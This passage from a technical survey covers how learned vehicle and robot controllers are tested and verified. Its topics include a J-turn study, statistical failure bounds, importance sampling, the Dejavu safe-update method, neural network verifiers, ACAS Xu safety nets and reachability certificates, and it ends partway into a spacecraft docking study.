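In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, steers hard so that it spins through 180°, and drives away forwards without changing its direction of travel. Engineers study it as a last resort for when braking can't prevent a crash. The car is limited by the friction of its tyres:

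$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z$$

Here $F_x$ is the force that speeds up or slows down the car, $F_y$ is the sideways force, $F_z$ is the load on the tyre and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A tyre that is braking hard has less force left for turning. If rain lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the total force available for braking and turning falls by a third.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a J-turn controller called G-Maneuver. It outputs a five-phase schedule that fixes the throttle, steering, brake and gear commands in each phase and sets the conditions for switching between phases. The two switching thresholds that matter most are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer.

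*ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) uses language models to revise the schedule after each simulated attempt. It reports success rates of 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupe, counting a turn within 10° of 180° as a success.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues set two acceptance criteria. For completion, the heading must change by 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller is active. For recoverability, the car must be settled when the controller hands over. During the last half second, it may turn no faster than 20° per second, and its sideslip may not exceed 15°. They then used STPA and ISO 21448 to choose what to vary, and ran all 1,152 combinations in the CARLA simulator:

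| What varied | Values | Runs that met both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1%, 20.1%, 4.9%, 22.6% |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | none at 0.5 s, 17.0 to 27.1% at the others |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 14.6%, 48.3%, 4.2%, 0.7% |
| Heading change at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90°, 105° | depends on the reverse speed |
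| Time of day | day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Time the run continues after handover | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7 to 17.2% |

The car completed the turn in 215 runs (18.7%), and 195 (16.9%) also met the recoverability criterion. It turned too little in 666 runs and too far in 271. The settings in the last two rows of the table check the test setup and, as intended, had almost no effect. The grid therefore covers 192 different combinations of physical conditions and thresholds, with six nearly identical runs of each.

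The study's clearest result is that changing the success criteria can change which thresholds look best. CARLA reports included a score from the team's own test software, which accepted a final heading within 25° of 180° and counted movement after handover. By this score, the best combination of thresholds was 18 m/s and 105°, with 54.2% success. No run with those thresholds passed the new criteria, so a team relying on the looser score would have chosen one of the worst settings. The car typically stopped turning at 158° and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had handed over.

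### Boundary search and coverage

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the test conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Naval test facilities use the boundary-finding algorithms described in the thesis to find what triggers faults in unmanned underwater vehicles. Searching near boundaries avoids runs that would only confirm an obvious pass or failure.

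Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a boundary search on the results of their full grid. The search starts with the 128 combinations of extreme values. Where one run passes and another fails along the same parameter, it tests the point halfway between them and repeats until the pass and the failure are adjacent. It then tests the middle of the grid, followed by every neighbour of each passing condition.

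The search used 631 runs, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 passing conditions. The 14 it missed were all the passes at reverse speeds of 14 and 18 m/s, and they were isolated among failures. The search would save fewer runs with a better policy, because if nearly every condition passed, testing the neighbours of every pass would cover almost the whole grid.

They report two measures of coverage. The Scenario Coverage Index, from *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is a weighted average of the share of each parameter's values that the tests have included:

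$$\text{SCI} = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{\text{values of parameter } k \text{ tested}}{\text{all values of parameter } k}$$

The search scored 1 on the index, the maximum, but four well-chosen runs would score the same, because no parameter has more than four values and the index ignores combinations. The search also found 92.8% of the boundary. This measure is more informative, but calculating it required running the full grid first.

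### How much of the drop comes from new conditions

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the drop from 90.11% to 16.9% to the test conditions. The results don't establish their conclusion that the policy is reliable in the conditions it was developed in and unreliable elsewhere.

The 16.9% is an average over a grid whose values the team chose, so it does not estimate the success rate on the road. A quarter of the runs are in fog, however rare fog is in practice. If the grid had included a fifth reverse speed at which every run failed, the average would have fallen to 13.5% with the same policy.

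Two of the grid's parameters are the policy's own switching thresholds, so changing them tests a different schedule rather than the same schedule in new conditions. Knowing how precisely the thresholds must be set is useful, but a vehicle in service would keep its thresholds from training. Neither paper states the original thresholds, and the J-turn study gives no result for the original schedule. The team could have obtained a proper baseline by applying the new criteria to its 98 runs of the policy in development conditions.

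In the published figures, 54 of 96 runs passed with the best pair of thresholds. None of the 24 runs with a half-second wait passed, so the pass rate for the other waits was 54 of 72, or 75%. In the half-second runs, the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road, which doesn't happen to a real car.

The fog runs have a separate problem, because the car was already rolling when they began. Only 14 fog runs passed in the whole grid. If we exclude fog as well, 54 runs with the best thresholds remain, including runs in rain. At least 40 of these (74%) passed, and possibly all of them. If the original thresholds were close to the best pair, the policy may have lost little reliability in new weather.

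The 90.11% is also a doubtful baseline because it appears to come from attempts made while the language models were still revising the schedule, so it may not describe any one fixed schedule. Finally, G-Maneuver is sensitive to when each phase starts because it can't correct its steering within a phase. A network that chooses a new command at every step might be less sensitive, or might fail in other ways.

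### Which indicators matched the real car

The team also performed two J-turns in a car park with an instrumented Mini Cooper, at the low reverse speed of about 6 m/s:

| | Real car, two runs | Simulator, average of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak turning rate | 40 and 128° per second | 150° per second |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
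| Peak roll | 2.6° and 1.9° | 0.25° |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues count heading change, sideslip and speed-adjusted turning rate among the indicators that match. The heading change does match, though there were only two runs. The sideslip match adds almost no evidence, because they calculated sideslip from the heading instead of measuring it directly. With their formula, any car that turns through about 180° will show a peak sideslip near 90°.

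The simulated turning rate poorly matches the real car's, even after allowing for speed. The simulated development runs peaked at 208° per second and 12.8 m/s, while the real car reached 5.6 m/s. Scaling the simulated turning rate down to that speed gives about 91° per second. One real run reached less than half of that, and the other exceeded it by 40%.

On a flat road, a friction coefficient of 0.9 allows a sideways acceleration of about 8.8 m/s², but the peak in the passing runs averaged almost twice that. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Until they correct the mismatch, the good results in rain are weak evidence that the controller can cope with a slippery road.

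### Signs of a weak test campaign

An assessor should compare the acceptance criteria with the reward. In *ManeuverGPT*, the language models tried to reduce the final heading error, and a run counted as a success if that error was small. A car that was still sliding sideways could therefore count as a success. At least one criterion should measure something important to safety that the reward left out, as the recoverability criterion does.

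The test conditions should also be compared with the training settings. If the ranges are identical, the tests can show that training worked but not that the policy tolerates anything new. For example, more variation in thruster strength would not have revealed the rate limit missing from the catamaran's simulator. The test plan should vary some physical properties that training kept fixed. It should also test the same policy under the original conditions, so that the team can measure how much each new condition reduces performance.

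Averages can hide clusters of failures in test results, as they can in training. Azdam and colleagues report a mean heading error of 9.09° for the sedan, within their 10° tolerance, but the largest error was 179.98°. A test report should include the results for each condition and a description of what the failed runs have in common.

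## How much testing supports how strong a claim

Test results support an upper limit on how often a policy fails, and the strength of that limit depends mainly on the number of independent trials. A few hundred trials without a failure are enough to show that a research prototype rarely fails. Showing that a policy meets the failure rates expected of cars and airliners takes far more trials than any test programme can run. Teams can get more evidence from each trial by testing rare conditions more often, combining simulated trials with real ones, or reusing data from a policy already in service, but each method adds assumptions that they have to check.

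### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A team that has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ would have to be to make that record unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the limit is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

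$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate is above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures in testing is less than 5%. Engineers call this 95% confidence. It does not mean that the policy has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was before testing that the policy would do so.

By this formula, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The simulated TurtleBot's 1,000 runs without a failure lower that bound to about 0.3%. The catamaran reached all 15 of its targets, which supports only the claim that its miss rate is below 18%.

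For a rate per mile, each mile counts as a trial. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to the US road death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Driverless fleets now in service have built up their own crash records.

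The 275 million miles are a minimum because they are enough only if there are no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing them without a death. To have a 90% chance, a fleet would need a death rate about 28 times lower than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. More common events need much less driving. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

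In aviation, a common target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent samples of the operating domain. Rerunning the same scenario in a simulator without randomness adds no evidence. Counting the J-turn study's six nearly identical runs of each combination as independent would overstate the evidence about sixfold. 275 million miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about driving in snow.

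### After a failure or an update

After one failure, the team needs the rate at which one failure or none would be unlikely:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

The solution is about $4.7/n$, so one failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Equivalently, the team needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Trials for a 1% bound | Miles for 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Flight hours for one in a billion |
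|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 275 million | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 473 | 435 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 628 | 578 million | 6.3 billion |

These numbers hold only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure. This gives a policy that fails 1% of the time a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

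A team that sees a failure usually fixes the policy. The count of trials then starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Routine software updates also restart the count. If the fleet of 100 cars received a new policy every week, it would drive 420,000 miles between updates. A week without a death would bound the fleet's death rate at about 710 per 100 million miles, roughly 650 times the human rate. A team can argue that some updates leave earlier results valid, but it needs separate evidence for that.

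Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* that compressing a policy after testing, even just to fit it on a small on-board computer, invalidates its statistical guarantee. They therefore search for very small networks from the start, between 0.5 and 7.5 kB, and test those.

### Importance sampling

The accelerated traffic tests of Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, in which a team makes difficult conditions more common in its tests than in service and weights each result to correct for the change. If condition $x$ has probability $d(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

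$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose a simulated boat meets a severe gust on one trip in 1,000. It fails on 10% of those trips and never on the others, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. A team that simulated 10,000 ordinary trips would expect one failure, and would see none about 37% of the time. If the team instead puts a gust in half the trips, it sees about 500 failures. To correct for the extra gusts, it weights each trip with a gust by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, which is again one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million trips to be as precise.

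The estimate depends on how well the simulator matches real conditions. If severe gusts hit one real trip in 100, the real failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulated trips makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on self-driving cars used importance sampling to get statistical guarantees, which can be biased because the real range of conditions is hard to model.

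The team can also miss a second kind of failure that it did not expect. Suppose weed catching a propeller also makes the boat fail on one calm trip in 5,000. The true failure rate is then about three in 10,000. Only 5,000 of the test trips are calm, so the team has a 37% chance of seeing no weed failures. It would still report a rate of one in 10,000, a third of the true rate, with a standard error of 4%. If the simulator contains no weed, the team will miss the failure every time. The same risk applies to the accelerated traffic tests.

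### Correcting simulated results with real trials

A few real trials can correct a large simulated sample if the team repeats each of them in the simulator. Suppose a car keeps an average of 4.0 m from other vehicles over 1,000 simulated drives. In 50 further drives, each run both on the road and in simulation, the average distance is 0.5 m shorter on the road than in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 3.5 m. The correction works even with a poor simulator, as long as both sets of drives are random samples of the same conditions.

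Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version for self-driving cars. With $n$ paired drives and $k$ drives in simulation only, their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here $F_i$ is the real result of a paired drive, $G_i$ is its simulated result, and $G'_j$ is the result of a drive in simulation only. The factor $\beta$ sets how far the estimate relies on the simulator. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

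$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%.

Luo and colleagues estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle in drives through intersections by combining 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated one, with 781 drives that were only simulated. This was as precise as using 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.99, partly because the simulator reconstructs recorded drives made with the same policy. It could be lower for a policy that leaves the recorded path.

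Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07 and the variance fell by less than 1%. Training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the improved estimate without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but that figure excludes the 50 trials used to train the network. By their formula, 145 paired trials would replace 200 real ones, so the saving was about five trials once training is counted. Badithela and colleagues report a saving of 20 to 25% of real trials with robot arms, and none when the gap between simulator and robot was too large.

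These methods estimate averages and help much less with rare failures. If none of the 138 paired drives had included a crash, the real crash rate could still be as high as about 2% per drive, because crashes that the simulator doesn't reproduce could be that common. A million crash-free simulated drives would not lower this limit without a further assumption about the simulator. Luo and colleagues also assume that the drives are a random sample of service conditions, but test teams often seek out difficult conditions.

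### Dejavu: testing a new policy on an old policy's data

Each of the methods so far requires the new policy to run on the real vehicle before anyone knows whether it is safe. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, presented a method called Dejavu that avoids this. It works as follows:

1. A baseline policy, already known to be safe, operates the real system.
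2. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from it, and then freezes the candidate's weights.
3. The baseline keeps operating, and the team records what it sensed, what it did and what costs it incurred, such as time spent too close to an obstacle.
4. The team reweights these costs to estimate what the candidate would have incurred.
5. After each batch of runs, a statistical test checks whether the candidate's average cost is below the limit. If it passes, the candidate becomes the new baseline and data collection starts afresh. If it is still failing when the data budget runs out, the team rejects it and keeps the data for the next candidate.

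The reweighting in step 4 is importance sampling applied to commands. Suppose the baseline slows down for a certain obstacle 40% of the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time. A recorded run in which the baseline slowed then gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a run in which it didn't gets 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. For a run with many commands, the weight at step $t$ is the product of all the ratios so far:

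$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $\pi$ is the baseline, $s_i$ is the state and $a_i$ is the command. The real system responds to a command the same way whichever policy gives it, so the ratios don't involve the simulator. A poor simulator produces candidates that take longer to pass or never pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

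The test in step 5 resembles a series of bets that the candidate is cheap enough. The capital $K$ starts at 1, and after each run it becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\right)$$

where $Y_n$ is the run's reweighted cost on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is a stake chosen before seeing the run. Cheap runs increase the capital and expensive runs reduce it. If the candidate's true average is at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The team can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the capital is high enough, without the penalty for extending a conventional test.

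The chance of error would still grow with each candidate tested, so Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among the candidates. It releases the budget in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole, and when a test passes, it reuses that test's share for later ones. In the experiments, the first test had an error level of about 1.9%, so its capital had to reach 53. The total budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the original baseline was unsafe. Dejavu therefore guarantees that, over an unlimited series of updates, the probability of ever deploying a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

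Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards and a grid of icy tiles. The "real" systems were also simulations, with different physical parameters from those used in training. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. On the running robot, it used an average of 9.6 million steps of "real" data, which would be about 53 hours of operation at 50 commands a second.

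### What Dejavu assumes

The guarantee depends on a safe baseline policy, and the team has to show that the policy is safe by other means or from its own runs. A new kind of vehicle may have no such policy.

The baseline must also sometimes give every command that the candidate would give. Many vehicle controllers always give the same command for the same input, so their recordings don't show what any other command would have done. To use Dejavu with such a controller, a team would have to randomly vary its commands and show that the variation is safe.

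Even with random variation, some weights can become very large. Dejavu caps each one at about 2.7 and assumes the cap never takes effect. Capping lowers the estimated cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. In the experiments, the average share of weight remaining after capping was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard task and 0.98 for the icy grid, so the assumption did not fully hold. For the running robot, losing 5% of the weight at every step could lower the estimated cost by up to 5, which was the entire cost limit. The policies stayed within the promised error rate when Tangri and Calliess measured their costs directly, but this is experimental evidence rather than a result of the proof.

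Finally, the environment must not change, and each run must be an independent sample from the same set of starting conditions. Worn tyres, a new season or different traffic would violate the first requirement. Tangri and Calliess name both requirements as limitations, because many systems operate continuously and change over time.

### Learning and verification in one loop

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) describes a pipeline that alternates between training a policy and testing it. The pipeline begins with a small region of starting states in which a conventional controller is provably stable under a simplified model. It trains the policy on a set of scenarios from this region using an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that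 score well. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails any of them, the pipeline adds those scenarios to the training set, resumes training and starts the next test from zero. Once a policy passes, the pipeline enlarges the region and repeats the process.

The pipeline establishes with 99% confidence that its final policy breaks a safety limit or falls below a performance floor in at most 1% of simulated scenarios in the region. A test with a fixed number of scenarios would need 459, all without a failure, to support this claim. The pipeline follows *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which pairs an evolution strategy with an existing statistical test that needs well over 1,000 scenarios. Only six of 25 publicly released policies for simulated walking robots passed the safety part of that test.

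The stated confidence applies to a single test. Each unsafe policy has up to a 1% chance of passing, and the pipeline keeps testing policies until one passes or it stops work on that region. If it tested 20 unsafe policies in a row, the chance that at least one passed could reach 18%. Dejavu divides its error budget to prevent this. A simpler remedy here would be one final test of the finished policy on new scenarios, with no retraining afterwards.

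Curcio and colleagues applied the pipeline to a cart that balances a pole and to a small four-rotor drone. The verified region was 6.14 times as large as the conventional controller's for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. These ratios appear to compare volumes, in four dimensions for the cart and twelve for the drone, so both correspond to an average increase of about 57% in each dimension.

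The policies then ran on real hardware at 50 commands a second, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The drone flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. In front of the fan, the conventional controller failed, while both learned policies completed the course. The policy trained with simulated sensor and actuator noise flew more smoothly and accurately than the one trained without it. On the cart, the policy trained with noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions, with and without the fan. The policy trained without noise took at least 14 seconds.

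Both learned policies had passed verification at the same 1% level, so the bound did not predict this difference. Policies from the first stage of the pipeline had also passed, but over a smaller region. One of these failed to stabilise the cart, and neither of the drone policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. A low failure rate in one simulator is therefore weak evidence about another system. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link between the statistical bound and real-world guarantees to future work.

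A 1% bound is also much too loose for a vehicle in service. The cart's hardware runs lasted 20 seconds, and a vehicle that failed in 1% of 20-second periods would fail nearly twice an hour.

### Average cost, share of runs and every run

Dejavu bounds the average cost, which can hide rare but severe runs, as the delivery vehicle's average time in unsafe zones did. For the running robot, each step above the speed limit had a cost of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, so a run that broke the speed limit throughout had a total cost of about 100. If a policy did this in four runs out of 100 and had no cost in the rest, its average would be 4, below the cost limit of 5. With this discount, a violation at step 500 also counts for less than 1% of one at the start. For collisions, a team would do better to assign an undiscounted cost of 1 to any run that contains one, so that the average cost equals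 the probability of a collision.

Curcio and colleagues' pipeline bounds the share of runs that contain any violation. This suits a safety requirement better, because good runs can't offset bad ones. The bound still permits violations in up to 1% of the scenarios, and those could all come from the same small part of the region. A vehicle that often started there would fail much more than 1% of the time.

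A bound on every run is a stronger claim. It means that no starting state in the region and no permitted disturbance leads to a violation. Random trials can't establish this, because $n$ trials without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of about $3/n$. The claim requires a proof, which applies only to the vehicle model it uses. The conventional drone controller had such a proof for a simplified linear model but still failed in front of the fan.

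## Proving properties of the network and the controlled vehicle

A proof can cover every starting state, which random trials can't, because it applies to whole ranges of inputs at once. Proofs about learned controllers address two questions. The first is whether the network's output, such as a steering command, stays within bounds for every input in some set. The second is whether the vehicle stays safe over time while the network controls it, which is much harder to answer because each command changes the next input.

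Current tools can often prove or disprove a property of a small network's outputs in seconds. Recent proofs about the whole vehicle mostly cover systems with two to six state variables, and they hold only for a mathematical model of the vehicle.

### Bounding what a network can output

A toy steering network with two hidden neurons shows how the tools work. Its input $z$ is the car's distance to the left of the lane centre, from −0.6 to 0.6 m. Its output $d$ is a steering angle in radians, with left as positive:

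$$d = -0.4\,\text{ReLU}(z) + 0.3\,\text{ReLU}(z + 0.2)$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the angle must never exceed 0.1 in either direction.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each term separately. The first term lies between −0.24 and 0, and the second between 0 and 0.24, so their sum lies in [−0.24, 0.24], which is too wide to prove the requirement. The true range is only [0, 0.06], because the output is zero up to $z = -0.2$, rises to 0.06 at $z = 0$ and falls back to zero at $z = 0.6$. The lower bound of −0.24 combines the first term at $z = 0.6$ with the second term at $z = -0.2$ or below, and $z$ can't have both values.

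Splitting the input narrows the bound. For $z$ from −0.6 to 0, the first term is zero and interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 0.06]. For $z$ from 0 to 0.6, it gives [−0.18, 0.24]. If we cut that second range into equal pieces of width $w$, the bound over all the pieces is

$$[-0.3w,\; 0.06 + 0.3w]$$

Splitting the input range into two pieces gives the interval [−0.09, 0.15]. Splitting it into five gives [−0.036, 0.096], which proves the requirement. Splitting requires more computation as the number of inputs grows, since ten pieces for each of five inputs would make 100,000 boxes.

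Better verifiers carry formulas in $z$ through the network instead of numbers, so that terms can cancel. Where a neuron's input could be positive or negative, they enclose its ReLU between two straight lines. With the best choice of lines, this method gives [−0.08, 0.12] for the toy network without splitting. After one split at $z = 0$, the formula for positive $z$ is exactly $0.06 - 0.1z$, and the verifier computes the true range.

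Exact solvers treat each ReLU as a switch. For a neuron with input $x$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, they add a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = x$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. The solver searches for switch settings that break the requirement. A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of settings, so the solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

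Branch and bound combines these ideas. The tool first computes a quick bound. If the bound is too loose to decide the question, the tool splits the input range, or considers separately the cases where one neuron is on and off, and then bounds each part. It repeats this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The best tools in an annual competition work this way on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

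The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such error while solving 3,164 queries, so a team should confirm an important proof with a second tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the on-board computer rounds, so a property proved by a narrow margin may not hold on the vehicle.

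### ACAS Xu and its safety nets

The best-known test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises turns using a table of scores that its designers calculated in advance for each possible advisory in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the table for turns exceeds 2 GB even after thinning by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks that approximate the table are much smaller, but a wrong output could turn the aircraft towards the other aircraft.

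An early prototype used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Reluplex, the first solver of its kind for deep networks, checked ten properties of these networks. It proved, for example, that they don't report "clear of conflict" when an intruder at a certain distance is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days and others never finished. Ladner and colleagues ran the same 186 queries in 2026 with a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, took one to two seconds for each of the first 28 queries in their published list.

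Ten properties cover only part of what the table does. A safety net, in the sense that Christensen and colleagues use, covers all of its entries. They compare the network's advice with the table at every grid point and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system searches these exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match. They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents:

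| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point however poor the network is, because a worse network only lengthens the list of exceptions. The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller problems. A plain list of the correct advice, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net. They estimate that tighter packing would shrink the VCAS version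 to about 20 MiB. The method may save more on the full ACAS Xu, where they count about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table, but they haven't tried it.

A checked fallback like this can cover a network's errors only if the correct answer is known for every input and the inputs are few enough to check one by one. A network that compresses a table meets both conditions, but a steering policy trained by reinforcement learning usually meets neither, because nobody has a table of correct commands and the measurements it takes as input vary continuously.

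Even for HCAS, the guarantee applies only at the grid points. The grid has 41 bearings to the intruder, about one every 9°, and the system rounds each real situation to the nearest point. A 2021 study used network verifiers to prove agreement over whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

Matching the table or satisfying the ten properties also doesn't prove that the aircraft avoids a collision, because that depends on a sequence of advisories and movements. A 2022 closed-loop study, cited in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), worked backwards from unsafe states and found that an early network compression of ACAS Xu was unsafe. Earlier researchers did prove some closed-loop avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS.

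### Following the vehicle over time

The toy steering network has the same weakness. Its output never exceeds 0.1, but it is never negative for offsets up to 0.6 m, so the network never steers right in that range. When the car is 0.3 m left of the lane centre, the network steers it further left.

Reachability analysis looks for such problems by computing a set of states that contains everywhere the vehicle could be after each step. If $R_t$ is the set at step $t$, $f$ is the vehicle model and $\pi$ is the policy, then

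$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_t \,\}$$

The modelled vehicle is safe for a given number of steps if none of the states it can reach in those steps is unsafe. The exact sets of reachable states have complicated shapes, so tools use simpler sets that are slightly too large, and the excess can grow at every step.

Suppose a better policy removes half the car's offset at each step, so that $z_{t+1} = z_t - 0.5z_t$. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within about 0.03 m after five steps. A method that bounds $z_t$ and $0.5z_t$ separately gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−7.6, 7.6] after five, which is too loose to show that the car stays on the road.

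Tools limit this growth by splitting the sets, or by bounding several steps in one calculation so that related terms can still cancel. They can also work backwards, computing which states could lead to a collision and showing that the vehicle never reaches them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward and backward calculations.

Instead of tracking sets from the start, k-induction looks at any short stretch of the vehicle's motion. To prove that a property $P$ always holds, it shows that $P$ holds for the first $k$ states, and that any $k$ consecutive states with the property lead to another one:

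$$P(x_t) \wedge \dots \wedge P(x_{t+k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(x_{t+k})$$

A larger $k$ can make the proof succeed, because it excludes more states that the vehicle could not have reached safely. But the verifier then has to analyse $k$ copies of the network together.

A certificate is a function of the state whose values prove something about the vehicle's whole path. A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that the vehicle settles at a target state $x^*$. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step away from the target reduces it:

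$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \qquad \text{for } x \ne x^*$$

For the policy that halves the car's offset, $V(z) = |z|$ meets these conditions. A barrier function $B$ shows that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. It is at most $\beta$ at every starting state and at least $\alpha$ at every unsafe state, with $\alpha > \beta$, and no step can raise it above $\beta$:

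$$B(x) \le \beta \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x,\pi(x))) \le \beta$$

Engineers also use barrier functions on board to limit commands as the vehicle moves. These functions are useful in proofs because every condition involves at most one time step. If the barrier function is a network, a verifier can check it together with the policy and the vehicle model as one larger network.

### The spacecraft study

In 2024, researchers tried all of these methods on one problem, docking a 12 kg spacecraft in two dimensions. The state had four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft had to reach a 0.7 m square around its target while staying within a speed limit that decreased as it approached.

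Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, succeeded with a certificate that combines the Lyapunov and barrier conditions:

$$V(x) \le \beta \quad \text{at every starting state}$$

$$V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{outside the goal, wherever } V(x) \le \beta$$

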